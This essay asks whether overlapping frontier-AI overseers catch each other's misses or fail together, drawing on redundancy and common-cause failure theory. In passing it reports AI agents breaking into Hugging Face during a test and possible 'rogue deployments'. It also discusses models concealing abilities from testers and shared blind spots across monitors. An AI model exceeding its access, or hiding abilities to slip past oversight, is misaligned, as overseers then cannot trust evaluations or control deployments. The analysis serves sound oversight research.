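# Do overlapping AI oversight bodies catch each other's mistakes or fail together?

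## Who oversees frontier AI, and what redundancy means

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models, and frontier developers are the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. No single authority is responsible for the safety of these models. Instead, a loose collection of overseers monitors them. An overseer is any body that can find a danger in an AI system or its developer and report it or act on it. Examples include a company's own safety staff, a government laboratory, a regulator and, in the broadest sense, a newspaper. Much of their work overlaps, and people disagree about whether that overlap prevents disasters or only appears to.

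Suppose a company trains a model that can break into hospital networks without human help. The company's safety team tests it and finds nothing alarming. An outside evaluator spends two weeks with it and agrees. A government institute runs its own tests, and a regulator reads the file and raises no objection. The company releases the model, and within a month someone uses it to shut down a dozen hospitals.

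All four checks may have failed through bad luck, since every overseer occasionally misses a dangerous model. Or they may have failed for the same reason. Perhaps the company mistakenly tested a version of the model with its hacking ability switched off, then gave that version to the outside testers and reported the results to the regulator. Adding a fifth overseer makes sense if the cause was bad luck, but if the cause was the wrong version, a fifth overseer who also received it would only add cost.

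### The overseers in December 2026

| Overseer | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety team | Training, internal use, test results | Urge a delay or a stop; management decides |
| Third-party evaluators (METR, Apollo Research) | Whatever the developer opens to them | Report to the developer, and often publish |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models before release, under voluntary agreements | Test and warn; it cannot ban |
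| Its US counterpart, CAISSI | Models that developers choose to share | Test and advise |
| EU AI Office | Incident reports, answers to formal questions, models it decides to evaluate | Restrict market access and fine |
| US states with frontier AI laws | Published safety frameworks, incident reports | Penalise breaches |
| Private auditors | Records that an audit opens to them | Report on the developer's compliance |
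| Press, staff and civil society | Leaks, public behaviour, published documents | Publicise, complain, campaign |

A developer's own safety team has the best view of a model because it works with the model from training onwards, but even that view has gaps. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon in November that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, as ECO reported in *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). (An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks without step-by-step instruction.) In the best-known case, more than 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.

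Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test models or review a developer's safety claims. Apollo Research is known for its tests for deception. METR, a non-profit, measures what agents can do on their own, and it also investigated the Hugging Face break-in. According to its *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for this work, though developers give it access and free use of their models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it more non-public information than outside evaluators had received before. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", though not ones that would have been hard to shut down. Evaluators probably could not have reached that finding from published documents.

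Anthropic and OpenAI are now expanding such evaluation work, as Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The newest variant is the embedded evaluator, who works inside the developer with access to internal systems. All of this depends on the developers' consent, since they can limit an evaluator's access or drop its evaluations altogether, as the Associated Press pointed out in a November story that La Nación ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

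Britain's AI Security Institute has the strongest technical record among the government bodies. Its researchers remove many of the restrictions in the public version of a model, test it on hard tasks and share the findings with the developer. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* stresses that the institute, unlike a regulator, does not approve or ban anything. On 1 December the institute announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved its hardest simulated attack on a company network. The institute spent five months building the test, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

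The institute's weak point is its access to models. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting any organisation outside the United States test it first. Later that month, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American officials had reviewed them. By October the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to a minister. He also conceded, in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

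The American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is in worse shape. It is part of the Commerce Department and, according to the Associated Press story, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute gets. The center has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the AP that its staff now report informally to a White House office. It still does some technical work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that the center developed with the company Scale AI to find where safeguards against misuse are lacking. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but did not make it public, according to CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains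 hidden*, so it is harder to establish the terms on which government testers see models.

The European Union's AI Office has the strongest powers on the list. It enforces the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, with a Code of Practice that spells out developers' duties. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November.

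Virkkunen said the Commission needed to ask those further questions because, although companies do report incidents, it has no overall picture and learned of some cases from the press. A group of civil society organisations made a related complaint in an open letter that Uuk (2026) summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. They said that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to check. So the overseer with the strongest powers depends heavily on the companies it oversees, and sometimes on the press, to learn of problems.

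In the United States, binding rules have come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them. California's law gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident and caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Illinois also requires independent audits and stronger channels for internal whistleblowers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit requirement gives private auditors a legal role. No federal statute overrides these state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers the FRONTIER Act, a bill that might override them. Its Democratic co-author now wants stricter state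 rules to remain in force if it passes.

Press, staff and campaigners have almost no formal power, but they sometimes learn things first. Virkkunen's admission is one example. The public learned about CAISSI's new reporting line from two former officials who talked to a reporter.

### Misses, false alarms and redundancy

An overseer makes a miss when it clears or fails to notice something dangerous, and raises a false alarm when it blocks or condemns something safe. Both errors do harm, and stricter tests usually reduce misses but cause more false alarms.

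Redundancy means having more overseers for a task than would be needed if each worked perfectly. Every real overseer misses things, so the government institute's tests may catch what the evaluator let through. If the evaluator were flawless, those tests would be a waste of money. Defence in depth is a related approach that uses successive layers of protection, each meant to stop what the previous one let through. The layers may do quite different jobs. Fire protection, for example, relies on fireproof materials, then alarms, then extinguishers, then an evacuation plan. For an AI model, the equivalent would be tests before release, monitoring afterwards, incident reports and finally withdrawal from the market.

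How much redundancy helps depends on how independent the overseers' failures are. Failures are independent when one overseer's miss doesn't change the chance that another will miss. Suppose each of the four overseers in the imagined case misses one dangerous model in ten. If their failures are independent, all four will miss the same model with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or once in 10,000 dangerous models. A fifth independent overseer with the same miss rate would cut that to once in 100,000.

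Correlated failure means that overseers miss the same dangers more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose the same four overseers each still miss one dangerous model in ten, but in 2 cases out of every 100 a shared cause makes all four miss. In the other 98, each fails independently with a probability of about 0.082, which keeps its overall miss rate at one in ten. The chance that all four miss is now 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082⁴, or almost exactly 0.02. That is one dangerous model in 50, about two hundred times the one in 10,000 expected from independent failures. Adding a fifth overseer affected by the same shared cause would barely lower it.

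The numbers are invented, but the same problem arises when judging a real system. Each overseer's own record is identical in the two scenarios, so someone who examined the overseers one at a time and found them all competent could not tell which scenario was true.

### Duplication and overlap, sequence and parallel

Two overseers are exact duplicates if they look for the same danger in the same evidence by the same method. Likewise, PBS News (*AP sources*, 2026) and La Nación both ran the Associated Press story about CAISSI, so someone who read it in both places saw only one agency's reporting. Exact duplication still guards against slips, such as an evaluator misreading a result, but it doesn't protect against flaws in the evidence both overseers use.

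Partial overlap is far more common among the AI overseers. For example, national authorities and the AI Office both enforce the EU's new ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, but the AI Office has a complaints tool only for systems within its own remit, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The overseers' recent work also covers different dangers. The British institute's December result concerned network attacks, CAISSI's new question set concerns chemistry, and METR's report concerned agents that escape their developer's control. The total number of overseers is therefore a poor measure of redundancy, which depends on how many of them look for a given danger with a real chance of finding it. For some dangers, that may be one or two.

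Overseers can also work in sequence, each examining what the last one passed and often knowing the earlier verdict, or in parallel, examining the same model without waiting for one another. If their failures are independent and any one of them can stop a release, both arrangements miss problems equally often. But in a sequence, a later overseer may rely on the earlier result. And when the first check stops a model, the later overseers never see it, so nobody finds out whether they would have caught the problem too. The White House's reported request in September would have turned two parallel checks, the American and the British, into a sequence.

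Giving every overseer a veto increases false alarms. If each of four overseers wrongly blocks 5 safe models in 100, and they err independently, together they block between 18 and 19. Frontier AI is far from having this problem, because few of its overseers can block anything. The developer's management decides whether to release a model, and the AI Office is the main outside body that can keep one from a large market. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) noted in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that an American business group was still asking in November for government authority to halt the riskiest deployments. Most of the redundancy is therefore in finding dangers. If three overseers report the same danger and management releases the model anyway, the extra reports have not helped.

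### Four positions

People who study or design oversight would give roughly four answers to the imagined case. Some think overlap adds reliability, because several imperfect overseers together can be safer than the best of them alone. Others expect overlapping overseers to fail together, because they share evidence, methods, people or money. A third group worries that an overseer who knows others are checking may take less care, so adding overseers can reduce care overall. A fourth group thinks a single accountable regulator does better, if it has enough staff and power for the job and no other body to blame.

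Milder versions of that last view already appear in the AI debate. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, proposed streamlining the EU's bodies to eliminate redundancies, though they favoured a mix of Commission departments and separate agencies over a single authority. In Washington the debate is mostly about rules. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes the head of a technology trade association who wants one consistent national standard and a Utah legislator who wants states to keep trying different approaches. A national standard would not by itself reduce the number of overseers, since several bodies can enforce the same rule, but they would all share any gaps in that standard.

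## The case for overlapping overseers

The argument for overlap began with unreliable computers. In the early 1950s, computers ran on thousands of vacuum tubes, any of which could misfire. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1952) showed that, under certain conditions, a designer could build a machine more reliable than its parts. Political scientists later applied his result to government.

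His simplest method feeds the same input to three identical machines and accepts the answer that at least two give. Suppose each machine errs with probability η and the errors are independent. The vote is wrong when exactly two machines err, which has probability 3η²(1 − η), or when all three do, which has probability η³. The total probability of a wrong vote is 3η² − 2η³. If each machine errs 10% of the time, the vote is wrong 2.8% of the time.

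The part that counts the votes can fail too. Von Neumann found that if it fails one time in six or more, repeated rounds of voting eventually make the output no better than a coin toss. In a more elaborate design, he replaced every wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal. With good enough parts, reliability rises quickly as the bundles grow. If the parts fail once in 200 operations, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions about 3 times in 100, a bundle of 2,000 about 3 times in 1,000, and a bundle of 10,000 about 3 times in 10 billion. He estimated that a computer with 2,500 tubes would need about 14,000 times as much equipment to run for eight hours between errors, and he called the method impractical with the technology of the day.

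### From machines to government

The political scientist Martin Landau brought the idea to public administration in 1969, in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. He opened with a flight that had a rudder problem. The pilot landed safely and later explained that he had used other features of the aircraft to compensate. Landau concluded that an airliner is reliable and adaptable because it is very redundant.

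Administrative reformers' ideal was an organisation whose units fit together perfectly and never overlap, according to a passage from Landau in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?*, an essay on military procurement. Such an organisation works only if every unit works. By the essay's calculation, a process with 100 steps that each succeed 99% of the time succeeds as a whole only 36.6% of the time.

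Landau took from von Neumann the claim that steadily adding redundancy multiplies reliability, so the cost may be quite manageable. Von Neumann's figures support the claim about reliability. Between 1,000 and 10,000 wires, each extra thousand divides the chance of a malfunction by between seven and ten. But that doesn't make the cost manageable for governments, because none can afford a thousand extra departments. The case for a handful of overlapping agencies rests on a different, simpler rule, which the next part derives.

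He also argued, without mathematics, that a policy becomes an experiment once it takes effect, and that without a comparison nobody can tell whether another course would have been better. He therefore wanted agencies to pursue several competing strategies separately and at the same time. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, he wrote that with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts", "error could not be detected". That is too strong, since accidents also expose errors. But if only one body tests AI models for hacking ability and it wrongly finds nothing, there is no second result to contradict it before an accident. Rocket launches are another example. The Pentagon was paying an average of more than $400 million per launch, and according to Acquisition Talk nobody could have known that this was too much until SpaceX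 offered launches for under $100 million.

In later work Landau blamed the pursuit of efficiency for stripping organisations of their protection. Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The Arrogance of Optimism*, described how Chrysler eliminated its stocks of parts to save money. A strike then idled 21,000 workers at plants that were not on strike, because they had no parts. Landau and Chisholm wanted independent experts to look for the ways a programme could fail, so that managers could add redundancy where a single failure would be devastating, rather than everywhere. A Boeing 747 has three inertial navigation systems for this reason. By the same reasoning, AI oversight needs several bodies to look for the few dangers that could cause a catastrophe, but not to check every form.

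### The product rule

Suppose any one overseer can stop a dangerous model by raising the alarm, and each overseer misses a dangerous model with probability q. The probability that two overseers both miss it is the probability that the first misses it multiplied by the probability that the second misses it given that the first did. If their failures are independent, the second probability is also q, so the probability that both miss it is q². For n independent overseers, the probability that all of them miss it is qⁿ.

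With four overseers and q = 0.1, as in the hospital example, that gives 1 in 10,000. A single overseer would have to cut its misses a thousandfold to do as well.

The overseers need not be equally good. If their miss rates differ, the probability that all of them miss is the product of those rates. A newspaper that catches only one dangerous model in five still removes a fifth of the misses that would otherwise remain. So an overseer that would be hopeless alone can be worth adding, which is probably the rule's most attractive feature for anyone who doubts that a very good regulator is coming. But many weak overseers are needed to make a miss very unlikely. If each one misses half the dangerous models, it takes 14 to bring the probability that all of them miss below 1 in 10,000.

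The gains also shrink in absolute terms. Out of 10,000 dangerous models, one overseer with a miss rate of one in ten lets through 1,000. A second cuts that to 100, a third to 10 and a fourth to 1. The second overseer prevents 900 dangerous releases and the fourth prevents nine. Whether preventing nine justifies the cost of a fourth overseer depends on how much harm each release would do. *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (Doran, 2011) describes legal scholars who defend redundancy in government as a failsafe when the stakes are high. They compare it to airliners that can fly on one engine but carry two, three or four.

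### Buses, trains and rival planners

Jonathan Bendor, another political scientist, tested the idea on public transport in three American metropolitan areas. He published the work as *Parallel Systems* (1985). An earlier report, *Redundancy in Public Transit* (1980), summarises the findings.

In the San Francisco Bay Area, a bus agency and a rail district ran overlapping services. Two long strikes stopped the buses, while mechanical trouble and labour disputes disrupted the trains. Because the two organisations were almost completely independent, one could keep running when the other failed, and together they were more reliable than either alone. When the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake later closed the Bay Bridge, many commuters switched to the rail tube under the bay, which had a great deal of unused capacity, according to Access Magazine's *Redundancy the Lesson from the Loma Prieta Earthquake*.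 Before the earthquake, efficiency reviewers might well have counted that capacity as waste.

In Washington, D.C., a single organisation ran both buses and trains. It performed better than Bendor expected, largely because its technical design was conservative. Its performance is evidence against the claim that a monopoly must be unreliable. But its managers concentrated on finishing the rail system and neglected the ailing buses for several years. Bendor found no clear evidence that the merger itself saved money, although cutting bus routes that ran parallel to the railway saved several million dollars a year.

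In the third case, which was about planning, two regional agencies in Minneapolis–St. Paul promoted rival transit designs. Their arguments drew public attention to the basic choices, gave the state legislature time to consider them, and made it harder for anyone to fix the outcome in advance. The final design was one that none of the participants had imagined. The dispute also became very personal, and Bendor suggested formal rules of procedure to limit this in future.

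Three case studies can't establish a general law, and a failed bus service is easier to notice than a failure of oversight. Passengers notice at once when no bus comes, and they take the train, but when an overseer misses a dangerous model, nobody may notice until the model does harm. The Bay Area case is therefore better evidence for having a backup than for having a second inspector. The Minneapolis–St. Paul case is closer to oversight, because each agency had a reason to look for faults in the other's plan.

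Bendor's cases also help explain why duplication is hard to defend politically. Washington's saving from the cut bus routes appeared in a budget, but no budget records the breakdowns that a spare route would have covered. Most administrators at the time assumed that duplication was wasteful. A 2010 law reflects the same assumption. Doran notes that it requires Congress's auditors to look for duplicative programmes every year and recommend which to eliminate. Congress had authorised a second engine for the F-35 fighter from a different manufacturer, but in 2011 the House of Representatives voted to stop paying for one of the two.

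Yet overlap is common in American government. Doran counts 82 federal programmes to ensure teacher quality and more than a dozen agencies that share responsibility for food safety. He attributes this to congressional committees that protect their jurisdictions. If he is right, overlap tends to survive where it suits legislators, which may not be where a missed problem would do the most damage.

### Misses against false alarms

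The product rule applies only to dangerous models, but overseers also have to judge safe ones. In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993), Larry Heimann built on Landau's work to examine how far NASA's organisation was to blame for the loss of the shuttle and its crew in 1986. In *Acceptable Risks* (1997), he compared NASA with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines can be sold in the United States.

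NASA can launch a faulty shuttle or ground a sound one, and the FDA can approve a harmful drug or hold back a useful one, such as a new treatment for AIDS. Politicians tell both agencies not to obstruct new technology and also to prevent any major accident. Adding reviewers doesn't automatically meet both demands, because the effect depends on how the agency combines their verdicts. Letting any one reviewer block a decision reduces wrongful approvals but increases wrongful rejections, while letting any one reviewer approve it does the reverse.

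The table assumes four overseers who err independently. Each misses 10% of dangerous models and objects to 5% of safe ones.

| Decision rule | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A single overseer decides | 10% | 5% |
| Any one of four can block | 0.01% | 18.5% |
| Any one of four can approve | 34.4% | 0.0006% |
| Two of four must object to block | 0.37% | 1.4% |

If any one of the four overseers can block a model, a safe model is released only if all four accept it, so 18.5% of safe models are wrongly blocked (1 − 0.95⁴). If any one can approve a model, a dangerous model is kept off the market only if all four catch it. The probability of that is 0.9⁴, or 65.6%, so more than a third of dangerous models are released, compared with 10% under a single overseer. A developer that could hire four evaluators and show a regulator only the most favourable report would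 in effect operate under this second rule.

Requiring two objections does better than a lone overseer on both kinds of error, for much the same reason that von Neumann's voting machines did. But it lets through 37 times as many dangerous models as giving every overseer a veto. Suppose that one model in 100 is dangerous and that 10,000 models come up for review. Switching from two objections to a single veto would prevent 0.36 dangerous releases on average and block about 1,700 more safe models. The veto is therefore worth having only if one dangerous release does more harm than wrongly blocking about 4,700 safe models. That is absurd for a model that gives bad tax advice, but it seems quite plausible for one that could help somebody start an epidemic, especially if "blocking" means a few weeks' delay for more tests rather than a permanent ban.

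### Benefits that don't depend on the formula

Several arguments for overlap would hold even if nobody could estimate a miss rate. One is that evaluators competing for a reputation for finding dangers have a reason to look where their rivals did not, much as the Minneapolis–St. Paul planners had a reason to attack each other's designs. Rivals may also exaggerate, so somebody still has to judge between them.

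A group of overseers can also survive the loss of a member. A government can abolish or underfund an agency, or an industry can capture it, so that it serves the companies it should be watching. If that agency was the only one looking for a particular danger, nobody is looking any more. The US Commerce Department's AI testing center, for example, has stopped publishing its research, but the British institute was still announcing test results for OpenAI's models in December. However, two overseers can't fully replace each other if one government can restrict the access of both, and the White House reportedly asked developers to make the British wait for new models.

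Overlapping oversight also helps people who try to report dangers. Landau and Chisholm observed that organisations tend to suppress their failures and punish whoever brings the bad news. If an engineer at an AI company can report a danger to only one office, a single dismissive official can end the matter. With several offices, she can go to a state regulator, then to the EU AI Office, then to a reporter. This helps only if each office looks into the warning itself, rather than just asking the previous one whether there was anything in it.

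### The assumption of independence

The derivation of qⁿ assumed that the overseers are independent, so the second overseer's miss rate on models the first has missed is still q. If the overseers tend to miss the same models, that rate is higher than q. If they always miss the same ones, it is 1, and four overseers catch no more than one does. An extra overseer's value is therefore the share it catches of the models that all the others have missed.

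Von Neumann listed independence among the conditions for his voting result, and he added components to his design to preserve it. These shuffled the wires in a bundle between stages, so that copies of the same signal would not be counted in the same vote. He warned that without the shuffling, errors could grow instead of cancelling out. He also assumed that every part had a constant failure rate, whatever its input or history, and admitted that this was unrealistic. It is unrealistic for AI overseers as well, because a model that is good at concealing its abilities is harder for all of them to assess. The formula also keeps each overseer's miss rate fixed when others join. The political scientist Michael Ting dropped that assumption in his model of shirking.

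Supporters who applied the argument to government were not always so careful. The legal scholars in Doran's account reason that food stamps and a tax credit for low-paid workers make poverty relief more reliable, because the success of one programme should be independent of the success of the other. But the same Congress pays for both and could cut both in the same budget. Bendor had better evidence from the Bay Area, where he examined actual strikes and breakdowns and saw that they did not spread from one agency to the other. Applying the product rule to AI overseers would require similar evidence about which dangers each one missed and whether the others missed them too. Reliability engineers express one form of dependence between components as the beta factor, the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables all its backups.

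## The case that overlapping overseers fail together

Complex machines fail more often than the product rule predicts. One reason is common-cause failure, in which a single cause disables a component and its backups together. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes several cases from aviation and spaceflight.

On 24 June 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines. They restarted after the aircraft descended below the ash, and the crew landed in Jakarta. A 747 can fly fairly safely on one engine, and the industry thought losing all four was so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. That estimate may have been sound for engines that fail separately, but it didn't account for ash, which stopped all four together.

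The European rocket Ariane 5 carried a spare guidance computer on its first flight, in June 1996. The software produced a number too large for the computer to handle. The spare was identical, so it hit the same problem, and both shut down. The rocket veered off course 39 seconds into the flight and broke up with four satellites on board. The spare protected against hardware failure, but the fault was in the software, so more identical computers would not have helped.

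Backups that differ in design may still fail together because they share a location or a mechanic. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and shrapnel cut all three hydraulic systems, even though each had its own pumps, its own fluid and a differently designed power source. On a Lockheed L-1011, several engines failed on one flight because the same staff had serviced all three and left the same oil seals out of each. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft across wide oceans must therefore have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine.

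### How engineers look for shared causes

Nuclear engineers met this problem early because a reactor's protection system has several channels that back one another up. Apostolakis (1975), in *The Effect of a Certain Class of Potential Common Mode Failures*, gives an example in which any one working channel is enough to protect the reactor. The example assumes that each channel fails by chance about once in ten years, a shared cause disables all of them once in a hundred years, and staff test the channels about every five weeks. Between two tests, the probability that four channels all fail by chance is 1 in 100 million. The probability that the shared cause disables them is 1 in 1,000, which is 100,000 times higher.

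In this example, the second channel cuts the total chance of failure from about 1.1% to 0.11%. The third removes only a tenth of what remains, and the fourth almost nothing. Apostolakis concluded that redundancy is meaningless beyond the point where the shared cause dominates. The shared cause already dominates with two channels, so his limit would rule out even the second, which is too strict.

An analyst looks for common causes of failure by listing the components that should back one another up and everything they share, such as a design, a room, a power supply or a maintenance crew. For each shared thing, the analyst asks what could go wrong with it and how many components would fail as a result. Apostolakis sorts the causes into design flaws, functional flaws, maintenance errors and events in the environment. Designers can guard against these causes through diversity, by using different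 types of equipment, monitoring the system in more than one way, keeping the backups physically apart, and having a second person review the first person's work.

Apostolakis thought it impossible to find every shared cause even in a simple system. He also argued that engineers cannot get the failure rates from past data, because no two systems are identical and the next multiple failure may be of a kind nobody has seen. Engineers have to rely largely on judgement.

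### The beta factor

Take four overseers who each miss one dangerous model in ten, so q = 0.1. Suppose that a tenth of each one's misses have a cause that blinds the other three too, so the beta factor, written β, is also 0.1. A shared cause then makes all of them miss βq of the dangerous models, or one in 100. Each overseer's other misses happen separately, at a rate of (1 − β)q, or 0.09. The probability that all n overseers miss is approximately

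βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

For four overseers, the chance that all of them miss the problem is 0.01 + 0.09⁴, or about 0.01007, compared with 0.0001 under the product rule. Adding a fifth overseer lowers it only to about 0.01001. In the earlier example of the hospital hacking model, β was 0.2 because the shared cause accounted for two in every ten misses.

Halving β would roughly halve the chance that all the overseers miss the same mistake, and adding more overseers could not do that, however many were added. If the model is even roughly right, the money for a fifth overseer would be better spent on finding out what the first four have in common.

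Engineers have some basis for choosing beta for hardware. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, includes a checklist that scores equipment on factors such as physical separation, diversity and staff training. The score gives a beta between 0.005 and 0.1. These values apply to equipment that somebody has tried to keep separate. Few people have tried to separate AI overseers in that way, so 0.1 may well be optimistic.

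The formula is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every overseer or none. A cause that disables three out of four overseers still leaves one who might catch the danger. Apostolakis noted that a complete analysis would include causes that disable two components, three components and so on, but he doubted anyone would ever have the data.

### Cases that are hard for everyone

The beta factor suggests looking for a particular event, such as an ash cloud. In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed that backups can fail together without such an event. Their paper, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, is about a method in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer compares the answers. People who used this method hoped that the teams would make independent mistakes.

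Eckhardt and Lee let θ(x) be the probability that a program by a randomly chosen team fails on case x. The average of θ over all cases is the ordinary failure rate, q. Two separately written programs both fail on case x with probability θ(x)², and the average of θ² over all cases is q² plus the variance of θ, which measures how much the difficulty varies from case to case. Unless every case is equally hard, the programs fail together more often than the q² predicted by the product rule, even if the teams have never met.

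For AI oversight, suppose 90% of dangerous models are easy to catch, so that each overseer misses them with probability 0.01. The other 10% are hard, and each overseer misses them with probability 0.91. The average miss rate is still 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.1. But the chance that all four overseers miss a dangerous model is 0.9 × 0.01⁴ + 0.1 × 0.91⁴, or about 6.9%.

| Number of overseers | All miss, if independent | All miss, with β = 0.1 | All miss, with easy and hard cases |
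|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 7.5% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.007% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.001% | 6.2% |

With these hard cases, 74 overseers would be needed to reach the 1 in 10,000 that the product rule predicts for four. The numbers are invented and deliberately stark, but a model that conceals its abilities would be such a hard case, no matter how separate the testers' offices and budgets are.

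Using a second method that tends to fail on different cases can help. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to cover such methods in 1989. Suppose a second overseer also misses one dangerous model in ten, but a different tenth of the models is hard for it. Only about 0.2% of dangerous models then get past both overseers, compared with the 1% expected from independence, because each overseer catches most of the models that the other tends to miss.

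Downer gives reasons to doubt that designers can count on different designs to fail independently. People with similar training who receive the same specification tend to produce similar designs. Somebody also has to decide what counts as different, and may choose differences that don't matter. Engines designed for birds of up to 4 pounds will all struggle with a 20-pound swan, however different they are otherwise. A better approach is to use different inputs, as when an aircraft measures its altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite. Even then, a single event such as severe buffeting could disturb more than one instrument. In the experiments Downer cites, diverse designs were safer than identical ones but less safe than independent ones would have been.

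### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported the best-known of these experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each version had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a reference program.

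Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst gave the right answer more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would have produced only about 130 such inputs. Eight programs failed at once on two inputs. Programs from the two universities also failed on the same inputs, so contact between classmates can't explain the whole result.

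Knight and Leveson later examined the faults with Susan Brilliant. They found that some programmers had made the same logical mistake, while others had made different mistakes that showed up on the same unusual inputs. The second finding is close to what Eckhardt and Lee had described, since those inputs were hard in more than one way.

Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of multi-version software, and his colleagues disputed the experiment. They argued that a stricter development process, with a better specification and more thorough testing, would have removed many of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested the assumption that versions fail independently on one program, and had shown that it was false there. They said they had not claimed that writing several versions was useless.

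By their own counts, adding a second version still helped considerably. An average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs, while two versions picked at random both failed on about 13, which makes the pair 54 times as reliable as one version. If failures had been independent, the pair would have been about 1,900 times as reliable, so anyone who simply multiplied the two failure rates would have underestimated the risk of both failing by a factor of about 35. The size of this gap for AI overseers is unknown. Institutions that judge models differ from students who write programs, and they probably miss far more than 700 cases in a million.

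### Applying the method to AI oversight

The same steps can be applied to AI oversight, where the layers are the developer's own team, outside evaluators, government institutes, regulators, and the press and staff who bring problems to light. Some of what these layers share is on record. Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models for hacking ability, states in *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* that OpenAI and Anthropic both use its evaluation suite. A flaw in that suite could therefore affect the verdicts on both companies' models.

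Overseers can also rely on the same results. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it trained versions to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user could achieve. Repeating that work would have been expensive, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead. They could criticise the method, and they made recommendations over several weeks. But if the training runs had gone wrong, the assessors would have been reviewing faulty data.

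Other layers of oversight overlap less. Britain's AI Security Institute argues in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that independent evaluations can reveal abilities and weaknesses that developers would not find. The institute builds some of its own tests, so a flaw in a commercial test suite won't necessarily affect its work.

The table marks which overseers could miss a danger because of each cause. The entries are judgements, and someone with inside knowledge might change several of them.

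| Possible shared cause | Developer's team | Outside evaluator | Government institute | Regulator | Press and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer supplies the wrong model version or faulty results | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| A test suite that several developers use has a flaw | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| The model hides an ability during tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
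| Nobody has thought of the danger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Release dates leave too little time for tests | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |

A regulator appears vulnerable to a flaw in a test suite because it mostly reads what developers report. The press and staff have the fewest shared weaknesses, but they often learn of a danger only after it has caused trouble. Somebody could find and fix the wrong model version and the flawed test suite, like the missing oil seals. A model that hides its abilities is closer to one of Eckhardt and Lee's hard cases, so another overseer using the same kind of test would add little.

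Nobody can estimate β yet. Doing so would require a list of models later confirmed to be dangerous, with each overseer's separate verdict on each model. No such list exists. Many verdicts are confidential, and a miss that never leads to harm may never be discovered.

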